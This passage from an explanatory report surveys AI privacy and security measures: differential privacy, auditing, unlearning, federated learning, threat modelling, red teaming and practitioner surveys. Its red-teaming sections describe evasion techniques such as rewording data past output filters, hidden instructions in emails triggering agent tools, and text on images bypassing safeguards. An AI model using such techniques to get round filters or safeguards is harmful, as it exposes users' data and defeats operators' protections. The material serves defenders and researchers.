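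The two results are compatible because Google sampled evenly from the training data, where most passages are rare, while Diwan and colleagues looked for the repeated text that the guarantee barely covers. Google hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can't count how often each passage appears in it. Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma for the contact details of people with common first names, and two of 200 answers matched real people. They say this isn't evidence of memorisation, since a model can produce a real person's details by chance.

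### Private fine-tuning and its errors

Most companies can't train a model from scratch, but they can use DP-SGD when they fine-tune one. Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026) presents this as everyday privacy engineering, and *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the method to a code-completion model that learns from private code. Sinha's threat model covers only attackers who want to extract the fine-tuning data. That limit matters because private fine-tuning doesn't protect data the model memorised before fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

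It can also make the model less accurate. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly newer than its original training data. They then had the model write articles on those topics and used another model to check each claim:

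| Training | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% |

At ε = 8, the model seems to have learned almost nothing factual about these topics, yet that ε still doesn't usefully limit membership inference. The model made up other content in place of what it had failed to learn. The differences are fairly small, and the difference between ordinary fine-tuning and ε = 16 wasn't statistically significant on the AI topics. On science topics, where GPT-J already knew more, the share fell from 56.1% to about 53.5% at both ε = 8 and ε = 16.

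Ramesh and colleagues also found that the private model often scored better on a common measure of quality, how well a model predicts text, even when its claims were less accurate. An engineer who checked only that measure would miss the loss of accuracy. The retailer could reduce that loss by using private fine-tuning to teach the assistant a tone of voice, which thousands of conversations share, and using retrieval for facts such as delivery times.

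### Auditing a guarantee

The proof behind DP-SGD applies only if the software does what the proof assumes. A programmer might clip the average gradient instead of each record's gradient, or add the noise in the wrong place, and the model would still train normally. Privacy auditors look for such mistakes by attacking the model. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes the goal as investigating how closely an implementation meets its theoretical guarantee.

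The auditor writes a set of artificial records, called canaries, and adds a random half of them to the training data. After training, the auditor runs a membership inference attack on all the canaries. Rearranging the earlier inequality gives a lower limit on the real ε:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

Suppose the auditor plants 3,000 canaries and holds back another 3,000. If the attack flags 600 of the planted canaries and 30 of the held-back ones, the rates are 20% and 1%, and ε is at least ln(20), or about 3.0. Even allowing for chance, a developer who claimed ε = 2 has made a mistake. Early audits required training a model many times, with and without a given record. An auditor who plants many canaries at once needs only one training run, which makes auditing practical for large models.

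The choice of canary affects the result. A canary made of random tokens may be too strange for a lightly fine-tuned model to learn, while an ordinary email is hard to distinguish from the rest of the data. Mitchell and colleagues generated canaries using a language model with its randomness turned up, which produced odd but mostly grammatical text. Because these canaries contain no real person's data, engineers can read them freely and plant several copies to test how readily the model leaks a secret shared by a small group.

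Mitchell and colleagues also audit synthetic data, artificial records that a model generates after training on real ones. Companies sometimes share these records, assuming they are anonymous. The auditor trains a second model on the artificial records and checks whether it assigns unusually high probability to the original canaries. This can detect the canaries' influence even when it is spread thinly over the whole collection and no single artificial record resembles a real one.

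An audit can disprove a privacy guarantee but can't prove it, since an attack may fail simply because it is too weak.

### Removing data from a finished model

If a customer asks the retailer to delete her records after it has fine-tuned the assistant on them, the most certain remedy is to repeat the fine-tuning from the original model without her data. Retraining is practical for a small fine-tuning run, but not for a large model that took months to train.

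Unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of some data from a model without retraining it from scratch. One method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, adjusting the weights to make that text less likely. Ha and colleagues summarise a series of studies in which attackers recovered the removed information by rephrasing the question, briefly training the model on related data, changing its internal activity, or just rounding its weights to save memory. This is probably because unlearning often suppresses the usual way of retrieving a fact but leaves the fact in the weights.

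Unlearning can also damage a model's other abilities. Ha and colleagues applied three methods to Llama 3.2 until it stopped revealing five protected facts. Its score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 0.71 to 0.32 with gradient ascent, to 0.53 with a second unlearning method, and to 0.02 with training to refuse. These figures exaggerate the usual damage because the researchers didn't mix in ordinary examples to preserve the model's abilities, as many unlearning methods do.

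An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it, without changing the model's weights. It can block anything that looks like a card number, which is an easy way to stop accidental leaks. But a user can get around the filter by asking the model to spell the number out in words or put a dash between the digits. A filter that blocks particular people's addresses also needs a list of those addresses, which becomes another store of private data to protect.

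### Overwriting a fact

Ha and colleagues propose replacing a private fact with a false one. Their tool, Whiteout, chooses a fake value, such as an address that doesn't exist, and has the model write roughly ten different sentences stating it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on those sentences as usual. The model retains information about the person and about what an address is, but it now associates the person with the wrong address.

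In tests on seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Whiteout stopped every leak the researchers checked for, even when they asked indirectly. The models' scores on general tests mostly stayed close to their original level, even with 500 protected facts in the three smallest models. The researchers also attacked three of the protected models by rounding the weights, searching for prompts that would break the protection, and retraining the models on four of the five original facts to see whether the fifth returned. None of the attacks recovered a protected fact.

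These results are much better than those for unlearning, but people who invent a defence rarely attack it as hard as others do, as Nasr and colleagues showed with prompt injection. Ha and colleagues' attacks also covered only small models, and only birthdays, email addresses and home addresses. They did not test an attacker who asks for a neighbour's address instead of the target's.

The tool also works by making a model state falsehoods. As a test, Ha and colleagues changed the birthday that GPT-4o-mini gives for Abraham Lincoln. They put the cost of protecting one fact at about 14 cents. Anyone with access to fine-tuning could use the same method to plant misinformation, so a developer would have to verify each request and the requester's identity.

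### Protecting fine-tuning data with two models

Segal and colleagues designed another protection for companies that fine-tune models on private data. They split the data into two parts, train one model on each, and combine the two models' predictions. If a secret appears in only one part, the model trained on the other part can make the combined predictions less likely to reveal it.

For example, suppose the next digit of a customer's ID is 0. The model trained on the record gives 0 a probability of 91% and every other digit 1%. The other model gives each digit 10%. An older method takes the lower probability for each digit and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which still gives 0 a probability of 53%. Segal and colleagues divide each probability by the geometric mean of that model's probabilities before taking the lower value, so that one very high probability doesn't distort the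 comparison. This reduces the probability of 0 to 15%. They also keep only the ten or so most important changes from fine-tuning and use the original model's predictions for the rest.

Researchers tested the new method on invented names paired with ten-digit IDs, training the model for 50 passes over the data to encourage memorisation. An attacker recovered the full ID 73% of the time from an unprotected model, 15% with the older method, and less than 0.1% with the new one, which didn't reduce accuracy on new text.

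Ordinary text still leaked a little. When the attacker had the beginning of a mathematical abstract from the training data, the protected model's most likely next token was correct 46% of the time. The rate was 84% without protection and 38% for abstracts the model had never seen.

The guarantee depends on each secret appearing in only one part of the data, so the retailer would have to put all of a customer's conversations in the same part, along with any other customer's messages that mention the same private fact. It would also have to run three models for every answer, although they can run at the same time.

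### Controls around the model

The retailer can use ordinary access controls to protect private data that the assistant looks up. These controls don't depend on what the model learned. The search software should identify the employee, find out which documents that person may open, and search only those. Checking permissions after the search is riskier, because a programmer may forget the check on one route, such as a cached answer. The index should reflect changed permissions and deletions within minutes.

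Customers' data needs similar separation. The retailer can attach a customer's identity to every stored answer, note and log, and have the database refuse any request that doesn't match it. The identity has to come from the login system, because if the model supplies it, a customer can claim to be someone else.

Keeping data for less time limits how much a single mistake can expose. If the retailer deletes full transcripts after 30 days and keeps only counts and error codes, a leaked log contains one month of conversations instead of five years. However, engineers who discover an attack in its third month may find that the evidence has been deleted. Encryption can help enforce the limit, since destroying the key makes every copy of the data unreadable, including forgotten backups.

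Some researchers have tried applying differential privacy to retrieval by adding noise to the scores that determine which passages the model receives. *ScoreShield* (2026) reports that, in one setting, answer accuracy fell from 55.5% to 39.4% at ε = 1, below the study's 46.4% baseline. Raising ε to 100 restored most of the accuracy, but an ε that high gives no useful limit on membership inference. The two goals conflict because differential privacy is meant to hide whether any one document is present, while a search is meant to find the one document that answers the question.

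Confidential computing protects data from the people who run the computers. Apple, Google and Meta use it when their servers process personal requests from phones. Google is extending the approach to an assistant's long-term memory, according to Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). In November 2026, Google also introduced a version of its TPU (an AI chip) that protects data and model weights while processing them. Google says this protection causes almost no loss of speed, according to Williams (2026), *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security*.

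Running a model on protected hardware stops an administrator from reading a customer's chat, but the model's answers still reach whoever asked the question. If a bug attaches one customer's notes to another's account, the system will show them to the wrong person even though the hardware is working correctly.

### Federated learning

A keyboard app can suggest better words if it learns from what people type, but few people would want to send all their messages to its developer. In the original form of federated learning, each phone downloads the current model, trains it briefly on the user's messages, and sends back only the change to the weights. The server averages the changes from many phones and sends out an improved model. Hospitals and banks can do the same with records they can't share.

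In federated learning, the server never receives the messages, so it can't lose them in a breach. But the changes to the weights depend on the messages and can reveal part of them. *DIST-FL* (2026) points out that people must still trust the server, which may be used to infer their data or interfere with the training.

Secure aggregation reduces this risk by letting the server see only a total. Suppose one phone has 5 to send and another has 8. They share a secret random number, 17, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 22 and −9, which reveal nothing separately but add up to 13. Real systems do this with many phones and long lists of numbers.

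The finished model can still memorise what people typed, as a centrally trained model can, and preventing that requires differential privacy. *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes a system for farms that combines these measures. Federated learning keeps each farm's raw data on the farm, confidential computing protects the model changes while the server combines them, and added noise makes it harder to tell whose data was in the result.

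Google has since moved most of this work off the phone. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones encrypt and upload their training data. A separate service, also running in protected hardware, releases the keys only to programs that Google has listed in a public log. The keys expire after a set time. Outsiders can read those programs to check that they add the right amount of noise.

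The new system used data from 17.8 million phones after about six days of collection, while the old one had reached 8.5 million in 38 days. Most of the available phones that the old system missed never received work from the server, and the rest were interrupted before they finished. In a live test of an English keyboard model, the new system cut the privacy loss to a third with no measurable effect on typing speed. Google measured this loss with zCDP, a different scale from ε, and the equivalent fall in ε is smaller.

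Google still calls this federated learning, although people's raw data now leaves their phones. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether one trusts the hardware. Under the old system, people had to trust the server to handle the changes it received properly, and outsiders couldn't check what it did. The new system relies on chips whose protection has known weaknesses, as Daly and colleagues acknowledge. *DIST-FL* also found that an attacker who controls the server can sometimes manipulate what enters and leaves the protected area, or return that area to an earlier state. So far, Google has used the new system only for models with up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

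### Choosing between the measures

The retailer buys its model and keeps most of its private data in order records, documents and logs. It should probably begin with access checks, separation and retention, and then decide whether it needs to fine-tune on customers' conversations. A company that trains its own models has more use for differential privacy and auditing.

| Measure | Leak it reduces | What can still leak | Main cost |
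|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | Any leak of the omitted data | Whatever remains | Some useful data |
| Removing duplicates | Memorisation of repeated text | Rare text, near-copies | Computing before training |
| Scrubbing | Direct identifiers | Clues in context, missed identifiers | Staff time, lost detail |
| Differential privacy in training | Memorisation and membership inference, for each protected unit | Facts repeated across units, anything the system looks up | Accuracy and computing |
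| Unlearning | Known facts in the weights | Facts that attackers recover | Damage to other abilities |
| Overwriting | Known facts in the weights | Facts that nobody has reported | False answers, checking requests |
| Combining two models | Fine-tuning secrets found in one part of the data | Secrets found in both parts | Three models for each answer |
| Output filters | Data in a recognisable format | Reworded or disguised data | Some harmless answers blocked |
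| Access checks and separation | Retrieval, memory and cache leaks | Facts in the weights, misuse by authorised staff | Engineering and upkeep |
| Short retention | Exposure of old logs | Recent logs | Lost evidence about faults and attacks |
| Confidential computing | Snooping by whoever runs the servers | The model's answers, hardware flaws | Special hardware |
| Federated learning in its original form | Theft of a central store of raw data | Clues in the updates, memorisation | Slow training, unreliable devices |

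## Do organisations test for the attacks they meet?

Before releasing an AI system, an organisation can write a threat model, have people attack the system, and run automated attacks against it. After release, it can monitor the system for problems. Surveys from the early 2020s suggest that most organisations did little of this for their models. Whether that was careless depends on how often models are attacked, and researchers disagree about how often that happens.

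### STRIDE and LINDDUN

Threat modelling usually starts with a diagram. For the retailer's assistant, an engineer would draw the chat window, the model, the search index, the order database, the tools and the logs. Arrows show how data moves between them, and lines mark where data from less trusted people enters. The engineer then asks how each part could fail. A checklist helps, since it's easy to stop after the first few ideas.

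STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, is the best-known checklist for security. Its letters stand for six threats:

| Threat | Example in the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger pretends to be another customer |
| Tampering | Someone edits a help page so that the assistant quotes a false refund policy |
| Repudiation | A customer denies requesting a refund, and the logs don't show who did |
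| Information disclosure | The assistant reveals a stranger's address |
| Denial of service | Someone sends so many long requests that customers can't get an answer |
| Elevation of privilege | An email makes the assistant use a tool that its sender has no right to use |

For each threat, the retailer can remove the feature, add a control or accept the risk. Each control then needs a test. If the software is supposed to block tool calls triggered by a stranger's email, someone should send an email with hidden instructions and check whether the software blocks the resulting calls.

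STRIDE assumes an attacker, so it misses many privacy problems. LINDDUN, a checklist from the Belgian university KU Leuven, covers seven threats to the people whose data a system handles:

| Threat | Example in the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|
| Linking | The retailer combines chats with purchases to build a profile that customers don't expect |
| Identifying | An analyst works out who wrote an anonymised complaint |
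| Non-repudiation | A transcript proves that a customer asked about an embarrassing product |
| Detecting | An error message reveals that a particular person has an account |
| Data disclosure | The assistant sends a courier the whole order history instead of one address |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Customers don't know that their chats train the model, or can't object |
| Non-compliance | The retailer keeps transcripts for longer than the law allows |

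Under STRIDE, it is a problem if people can deny what they did. Under LINDDUN, it can be a problem if they can't.

Neither checklist helps with anything missing from the diagram. If the diagram leaves out the payroll software that the retailer rents from a supplier, nobody will ask how an attacker could get in through it.

### Red teaming at Microsoft

A red team begins with a goal, such as obtaining another customer's address, and rules about which systems it may access. Its members study the system, try attacks, and record exactly what they typed and what happened. After the engineers fix the problems, the team should try again with different wording, because a fix may block only the original attack.

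The most detailed public account of this work is *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Kumar, Zunger and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team, covering over 100 products. It describes each finding by the system, the person using it, the technique, the weakness and the harm. That person may be an attacker or an ordinary customer who triggers a harmful answer by accident.

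They advise testers to begin with what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that can't decode a scrambled message can't follow instructions hidden in one, so the team can skip that attack. An invented fact is more serious in a medical assistant than in a story-writing program.

Another of the eight lessons is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". The team found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, or better. In one case, testers got past an image-reading model's safeguards by writing harmful instructions on a picture. But Kumar, Zunger and colleagues don't say in how many operations a simple method was enough, so their "often" rests on the judgement of experienced testers.

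Some of the weaknesses did not involve a model. One video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling program. By uploading a specially made file, an attacker could have made Microsoft's server send requests to internal systems that outsiders can't reach. The fix was to update FFmpeg and isolate it, the same as in a product without AI.

Kumar, Zunger and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark measures how often a model fails in known ways, while a red team looks for new ones. Red-team results are therefore hard to compare. If one team finds three problems and another finds ten, the first may have tested a safer product or had less time.

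In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed recent red-teaming exercises and the research literature and found significant open questions about what the term means. They accept that the practice can help a company make its products safer, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". "We red-teamed it" is therefore a weak assurance, and a customer would learn more from knowing who attacked the product, for how long, with what access, and which problems remain.

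### Automated attacks and monitoring

An automated attack suite sends many hostile inputs to a system and scores the responses. PyRIT, a free tool from Microsoft's red team, can translate or encode a prompt, have one model carry on a hostile conversation with another, and use a third model to judge whether the attack worked. Engineers can run a suite whenever they change the model, the system prompt or a tool, to check that an old weakness hasn't returned. People still need to read a sample of the results, because the judging model makes mistakes.

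A clean result proves less than it seems to. If *n* independent attempts all fail, a rough 95% upper limit on the true success rate is

3 / n

If all 300 test attacks fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, which is enough for a persistent attacker. That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test suite, and Nasr and colleagues found that attacks can succeed much more often when someone adapts them to a defence.

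Monitoring can catch some of what testing missed. The retailer could set an alert for lookups of many different customers in a single conversation. It could also plant a fake customer record that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so any attempt to read it would be a strong warning.

Detectors that read every conversation produce more false alarms. Suppose that 10 of the retailer's 100,000 daily conversations are attacks. A detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces about 100 false alarms a day. If it wrongly flags 1%, it produces about 1,000, and the analysts will probably stop reading its alerts.

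All of this works only if the software records the right events and sends them to people who understand them. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) found that security analysts could not see what was happening inside their companies' machine learning systems. The paper recommended sending records of important model activity to the system analysts already use for other alerts.

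### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues also wanted a shared catalogue of attacks on models. Security analysts already had one for conventional hacking, ATT&CK, from the US non-profit MITRE. MITRE now has a similar catalogue for AI, ATLAS. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, from researching the target to causing damage, and includes case studies and possible defences.

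ATLAS mainly contributes a common vocabulary, which Microsoft's red team uses to label attacks. If the retailer and its model supplier use the same labels, they can compare their test reports and notice, for example, that neither has tested for poisoned documents in the search index. ATLAS case studies include both real attacks and researchers' demonstrations, so an entry shows that a technique is possible but not that it is common.

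OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, lists the top ten risks for language model applications. The 2025 edition puts prompt injection first and disclosure of sensitive information second. It also includes supply-chain weaknesses, poisoned data and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools or permissions than it needs. A small company without a specialist can work through the list in an afternoon. The order reflects the judgement of OWASP's contributors and doesn't establish which risk causes the most damage.

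Companies also need people who can apply this guidance. Appel (2025) reviewed the literature in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* and concluded that the MITRE and NIST frameworks require training that practitioners often lack. Appel proposes adding a security section to model cards, the short documents that developers publish with their models, so that at least some of the information reaches people who would not read the frameworks.

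### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Much of the research on attacking models assumes a patient attacker with a good grasp of mathematics. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defending against mathematical attacks.

In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They had also asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses machine learning to spot fake web pages. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the others,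 the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

Their explanation is that attackers choose the working method that takes the least effort. They looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer the faster method, but research papers usually count an attacker's queries and ignore the hours of work.

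Working systems are also harder to probe than a model in a laboratory. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block high-volume attacks, and spammers don't immediately learn which attempts worked, so it is difficult for them to improve an attack by trial and error.

The claim remains hard to prove, and a slide near the end of the talk reads, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Someone who finds a doctored refund photo usually can't tell whether the customer computed a gradient or made lucky guesses. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

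Critics reply that attacks go unreported. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, say the known cases may understate the true number because attacks on models are hard to detect. Companies that don't look for attacks have few to report, and none of the 21 practitioners interviewed for the paper monitored their models for such attacks.

Mink and colleagues also list real attacks. Attackers poisoned a malware detection system at VirusTotal, a file-checking service, so that it labelled harmless files as malicious. Others fooled the facial recognition system of the Chinese financial company Ant Group to impersonate its customers. Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post discriminatory messages. These cases show that people do attack models, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that attackers rarely use gradients. Tay's users, for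 example, only had to send it offensive tweets.

The best count from inside companies comes from Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, who surveyed 139 people working with machine learning. Twenty-four (17.3%) said that someone or something had got around one of their AI systems. The researchers sorted their descriptions as follows:

- Five described attacks on a model. In one, job applicants gamed a recruitment system. In another, workers who were labelling training data feared that automation would replace them, and delayed or sabotaged the work. Two others concerned recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which may not have been deliberate.
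- Six described data breaches.
- Four described conventional attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
- Nine were too vague to classify.

Attacks on models were a minority of the incidents the researchers could classify, and none of the descriptions they quote involves gradients. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, so the sample is not random. Participants may also have missed attacks or chosen not to mention them.

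Gradients can help defenders even if attackers never compute them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could use much the same strategy as a gradient attack by making random changes to a file and keeping whichever worked best. Testing with gradients can find weaknesses that such an attacker might reach more slowly. Real attackers do adapt to machine learning. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites more than 9,000 phishing sites that evaded a commercial detector, made by attackers who used their knowledge of phishing. These appear to be the pages from the 2023 talk, where the researchers said only that the detector was uncertain about them.

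Prompt injection changes the argument more than any of these objections does. In 2022, an attacker with simple methods could often ignore the model and steal a password. With a language model, a simple method can work on the model itself, because the attack may be ordinary text in an email. Apruzzese and colleagues were probably right about how attackers behave, but their finding no longer gives companies a good reason to neglect attacks on models. Few cases of real harm have been documented so far. Researchers found EchoLeak, for example, but Microsoft saw no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

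### Three incidents

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's software. DeepSeek secured the database soon after Wiz reported the problem. The weakness was entirely in ordinary software, so a team testing DeepSeek's model for jailbreaks would have missed it. A routine scan of the company's public servers could have found it in minutes.

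The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic also began outside the model. Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents reportedly exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

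Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the breach was, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Cathedral said it had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion did not reach model weights, source code or conversations with its models. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed accepted research standards.

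Cathedral has an interest in describing the event as a dramatic demonstration, and Anthropic in describing it as a minor incident, but they agree that outsiders got in. According to the accounts, the weakness was in other companies' software. AI was involved only as the attacker's tool. For Anthropic's employees, a leak of salary records would be a privacy failure even if no model weights leaked.

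The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face can't be confidently classified as a failure of a model or of ordinary software. The company said that an AI agent was behind the breach of its internal systems, according to Axios. But an agent can exploit a stolen password or an unpatched server just as a person can, so its involvement doesn't establish where the weakness lay.

These incidents give only limited support to the view that ordinary software matters most. Researchers found the weaknesses at DeepSeek and Anthropic, so those two cases show what was possible but little about what criminals usually do. Any public record will also be skewed towards ordinary failures, because exposed databases are easy to find and confirm from outside, while a poisoned model may go unnoticed for years.

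Real attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, a chatbot that let them reach a flaw in ordinary code. A company that tested only its model or only its conventional software could have missed the problem.

### What practitioners know

Early studies found that few people were ready to run such tests. Kumar, Nyström and their Microsoft colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their systems. One analyst worried far more about targeted phishing emails and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular machine learning software from large companies was already secure against these attacks.

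The sample included no startups, and 22 of the organisations worked in fields where security is especially important, such as banking, health care and cybersecurity. Such organisations might be better prepared than most.

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 83 practitioners between July and October 2020. After a brief explanation of evasion, poisoning, model inversion and impersonation (in which an attacker tricks a model into identifying them as someone else), 24% of participants said they had never heard of any of these attacks. About two-thirds said that securing models was important or very important, but they were no better informed than the rest. Awareness rose with years of machine learning experience, while academic degrees made no clear difference.

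Most of these participants worked in Europe, and most had only one to three years of experience. They were unpaid volunteers who knew the survey was about security and privacy. Boenisch and colleagues acknowledge that this may have attracted people already interested in these topics, in which case awareness among practitioners generally was even lower.

Mink and colleagues tried to find out why so little had changed. Nearly half of the people they interviewed didn't know about attacks on models, and only one had ever put a defence in place. Employers and clients didn't ask for defences, courses rarely covered them, and research papers were hard to apply. Some participants thought machine learning and security were unrelated. The three who had come across the subject at university could each name a threat, but none could describe a specific defence. In many companies, it was unclear who was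 responsible for defending models, and the machine learning and security teams hardly spoke to each other.

One exception was a participant working on military intelligence, who encountered attacks on models all the time and had colleagues who specialised in them. This suggests that practitioners learn about these attacks when they expect to face them. Grosse and colleagues similarly found that organisations had more protective measures in place if they had experienced an incident or thought one likely. The most common reason participants gave for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders couldn't get at their training data. That may be a sensible judgement for a company that trains a model on its own clinical studies, but it would be a poor one for a model trained on the web.

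Mink and colleagues recruited through a freelancing website, so their participants, mostly young men, may not resemble staff at large companies. The researchers didn't mention security when recruiting, which avoided the bias in the 2020 survey.

All this evidence is old by the field's standards. Three of the four studies, by Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, Boenisch and colleagues, and Grosse and colleagues, came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Mink and colleagues published in August 2023, but they interviewed people who built predictive models, for example to forecast sales or classify images. None of the four can show how many of today's companies test their assistants for prompt injection. Awareness has probably improved, since employers now advertise for AI red teamers and prompt injection is much easier to explain than a gradient-based attack.

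*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Five had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Respondents with a background in security tended to worry more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. With 12 people and several statistical tests, either result about background could easily be due to chance.

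The students, most of whom specialised in information security, played two hacking games. In one, they carried out a small poisoning attack by feeding a bakery's chatbot misleading messages until it confused one product with another. Before the games, nine of the 15 had learned about breaking into websites from this kind of exercise, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning that way. Afterwards, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security. But the study doesn't really support a comparison between industry and academia, because the two groups answered different questions and students aren't a good stand-in for academic researchers.

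Kakkad and colleagues also asked the professionals about the STRIDE threats. The professionals considered information disclosure and tampering the most critical for machine learning, and were least concerned about denial of service and elevation of privilege. That ranking makes sense for a model that only sorts pictures or predicts sales, but it fits an agent badly, because a stranger whose email makes the agent use its tools has gained privileges.

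## When do security and privacy measures work against each other?

Some measures that protect a system from attackers expose the people whose data it uses, and some privacy measures make attacks easier. Adversarial training, for example, makes a classifier harder to fool but can also make it easier to tell whose images it was trained on. Conversation records cause another conflict, because security engineers need them to catch attackers and privacy engineers would rather delete them.

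### How adversarial training exposes its training data

In ordinary training, a classifier learns to label each training image correctly. In adversarial training, it also learns to give the same label to slightly altered versions of that image. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) argued in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* that this increases each image's influence on the finished model. The model's answers stay stable when a training image is slightly altered, but often change when a new image is, and an attacker can look for this difference to infer whether an image was used in training.

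Under attack, a CIFAR-10 network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method correctly classified 96% of its training images but only 47% of new images. To test whether an image was in the training data, Song and colleagues altered it with PGD and measured the model's confidence in the correct label. If the confidence stayed above a threshold, they counted the image as part of the training data.

Half of the test images were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers doubled the attack's margin over 50% and called the result its advantage, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect attack:

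| Images | Advantage, ordinary training | Advantage, adversarial training with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Face (38 people) | 11.7% | 37.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 14.2% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.9% | 51.3% |

These figures use the best possible threshold, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

Two other experiments support the explanation. When Song and colleagues removed a few training images and retrained, the adversarially trained model's confidence in those images changed more than the ordinary model's did. They also varied the share of images that got adversarial training. A simpler attack, using unaltered images, was right 57.4% of the time with ordinary training, 67.2% when half the images got adversarial training, and 74.9% when all of them did.

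But models trained with three defences that come with a mathematical guarantee leaked almost nothing on Fashion-MNIST, where the attack was right at most 52.7% of the time. Those models also fitted their training images poorly. On the face images, which the models fitted well, one of these defences raised the attack's advantage to 52.1%, about 4.5 times its advantage against the ordinary model.

This probably matters little for the retailer, since few customers would mind if a stranger learned that their broken vase was in the training data. It matters more for a hospital that trains a classifier on patients' scans. The result is also weak evidence about large language models, which are mostly trained on each text once and don't usually get this kind of training.

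### More robustness need not mean more leakage

Song and colleagues' simplest attack used one confidence threshold for every image. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, found that attacks of this kind are worst at identifying the images most at risk. On CIFAR-100, one such attack was right 75.6% of the time overall. When limited to wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members, it found 0.08% of members, no better than guessing.

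They therefore repeated the comparison with a much stronger attack that uses 127 reference models. These are the results for CIFAR-10, with the same limit on false alarms:

| Training method | Correct under PGD attack | Members identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 8.2% |
| PGD | 38.8% | 23.8% |
| TRADES | 45.2% | 17.9% |
| AWP | 45.9% | 10.6% |
| TRADES with AWP | 48.8% | 12.4% |

TRADES rewards a model for giving similar answers to an image and its altered version. During training, AWP alters the model's weights as well as the images. The AWP models were more robust than the PGD models and just as accurate on normal images, yet they exposed fewer than half as many members. Their leakage was only 2.4 points higher than with ordinary training, which is less than the typical variation among the AWP models. On CIFAR-100, AWP raised leakage from 34.2% to 39.9%, while PGD raised it to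 68.6%.

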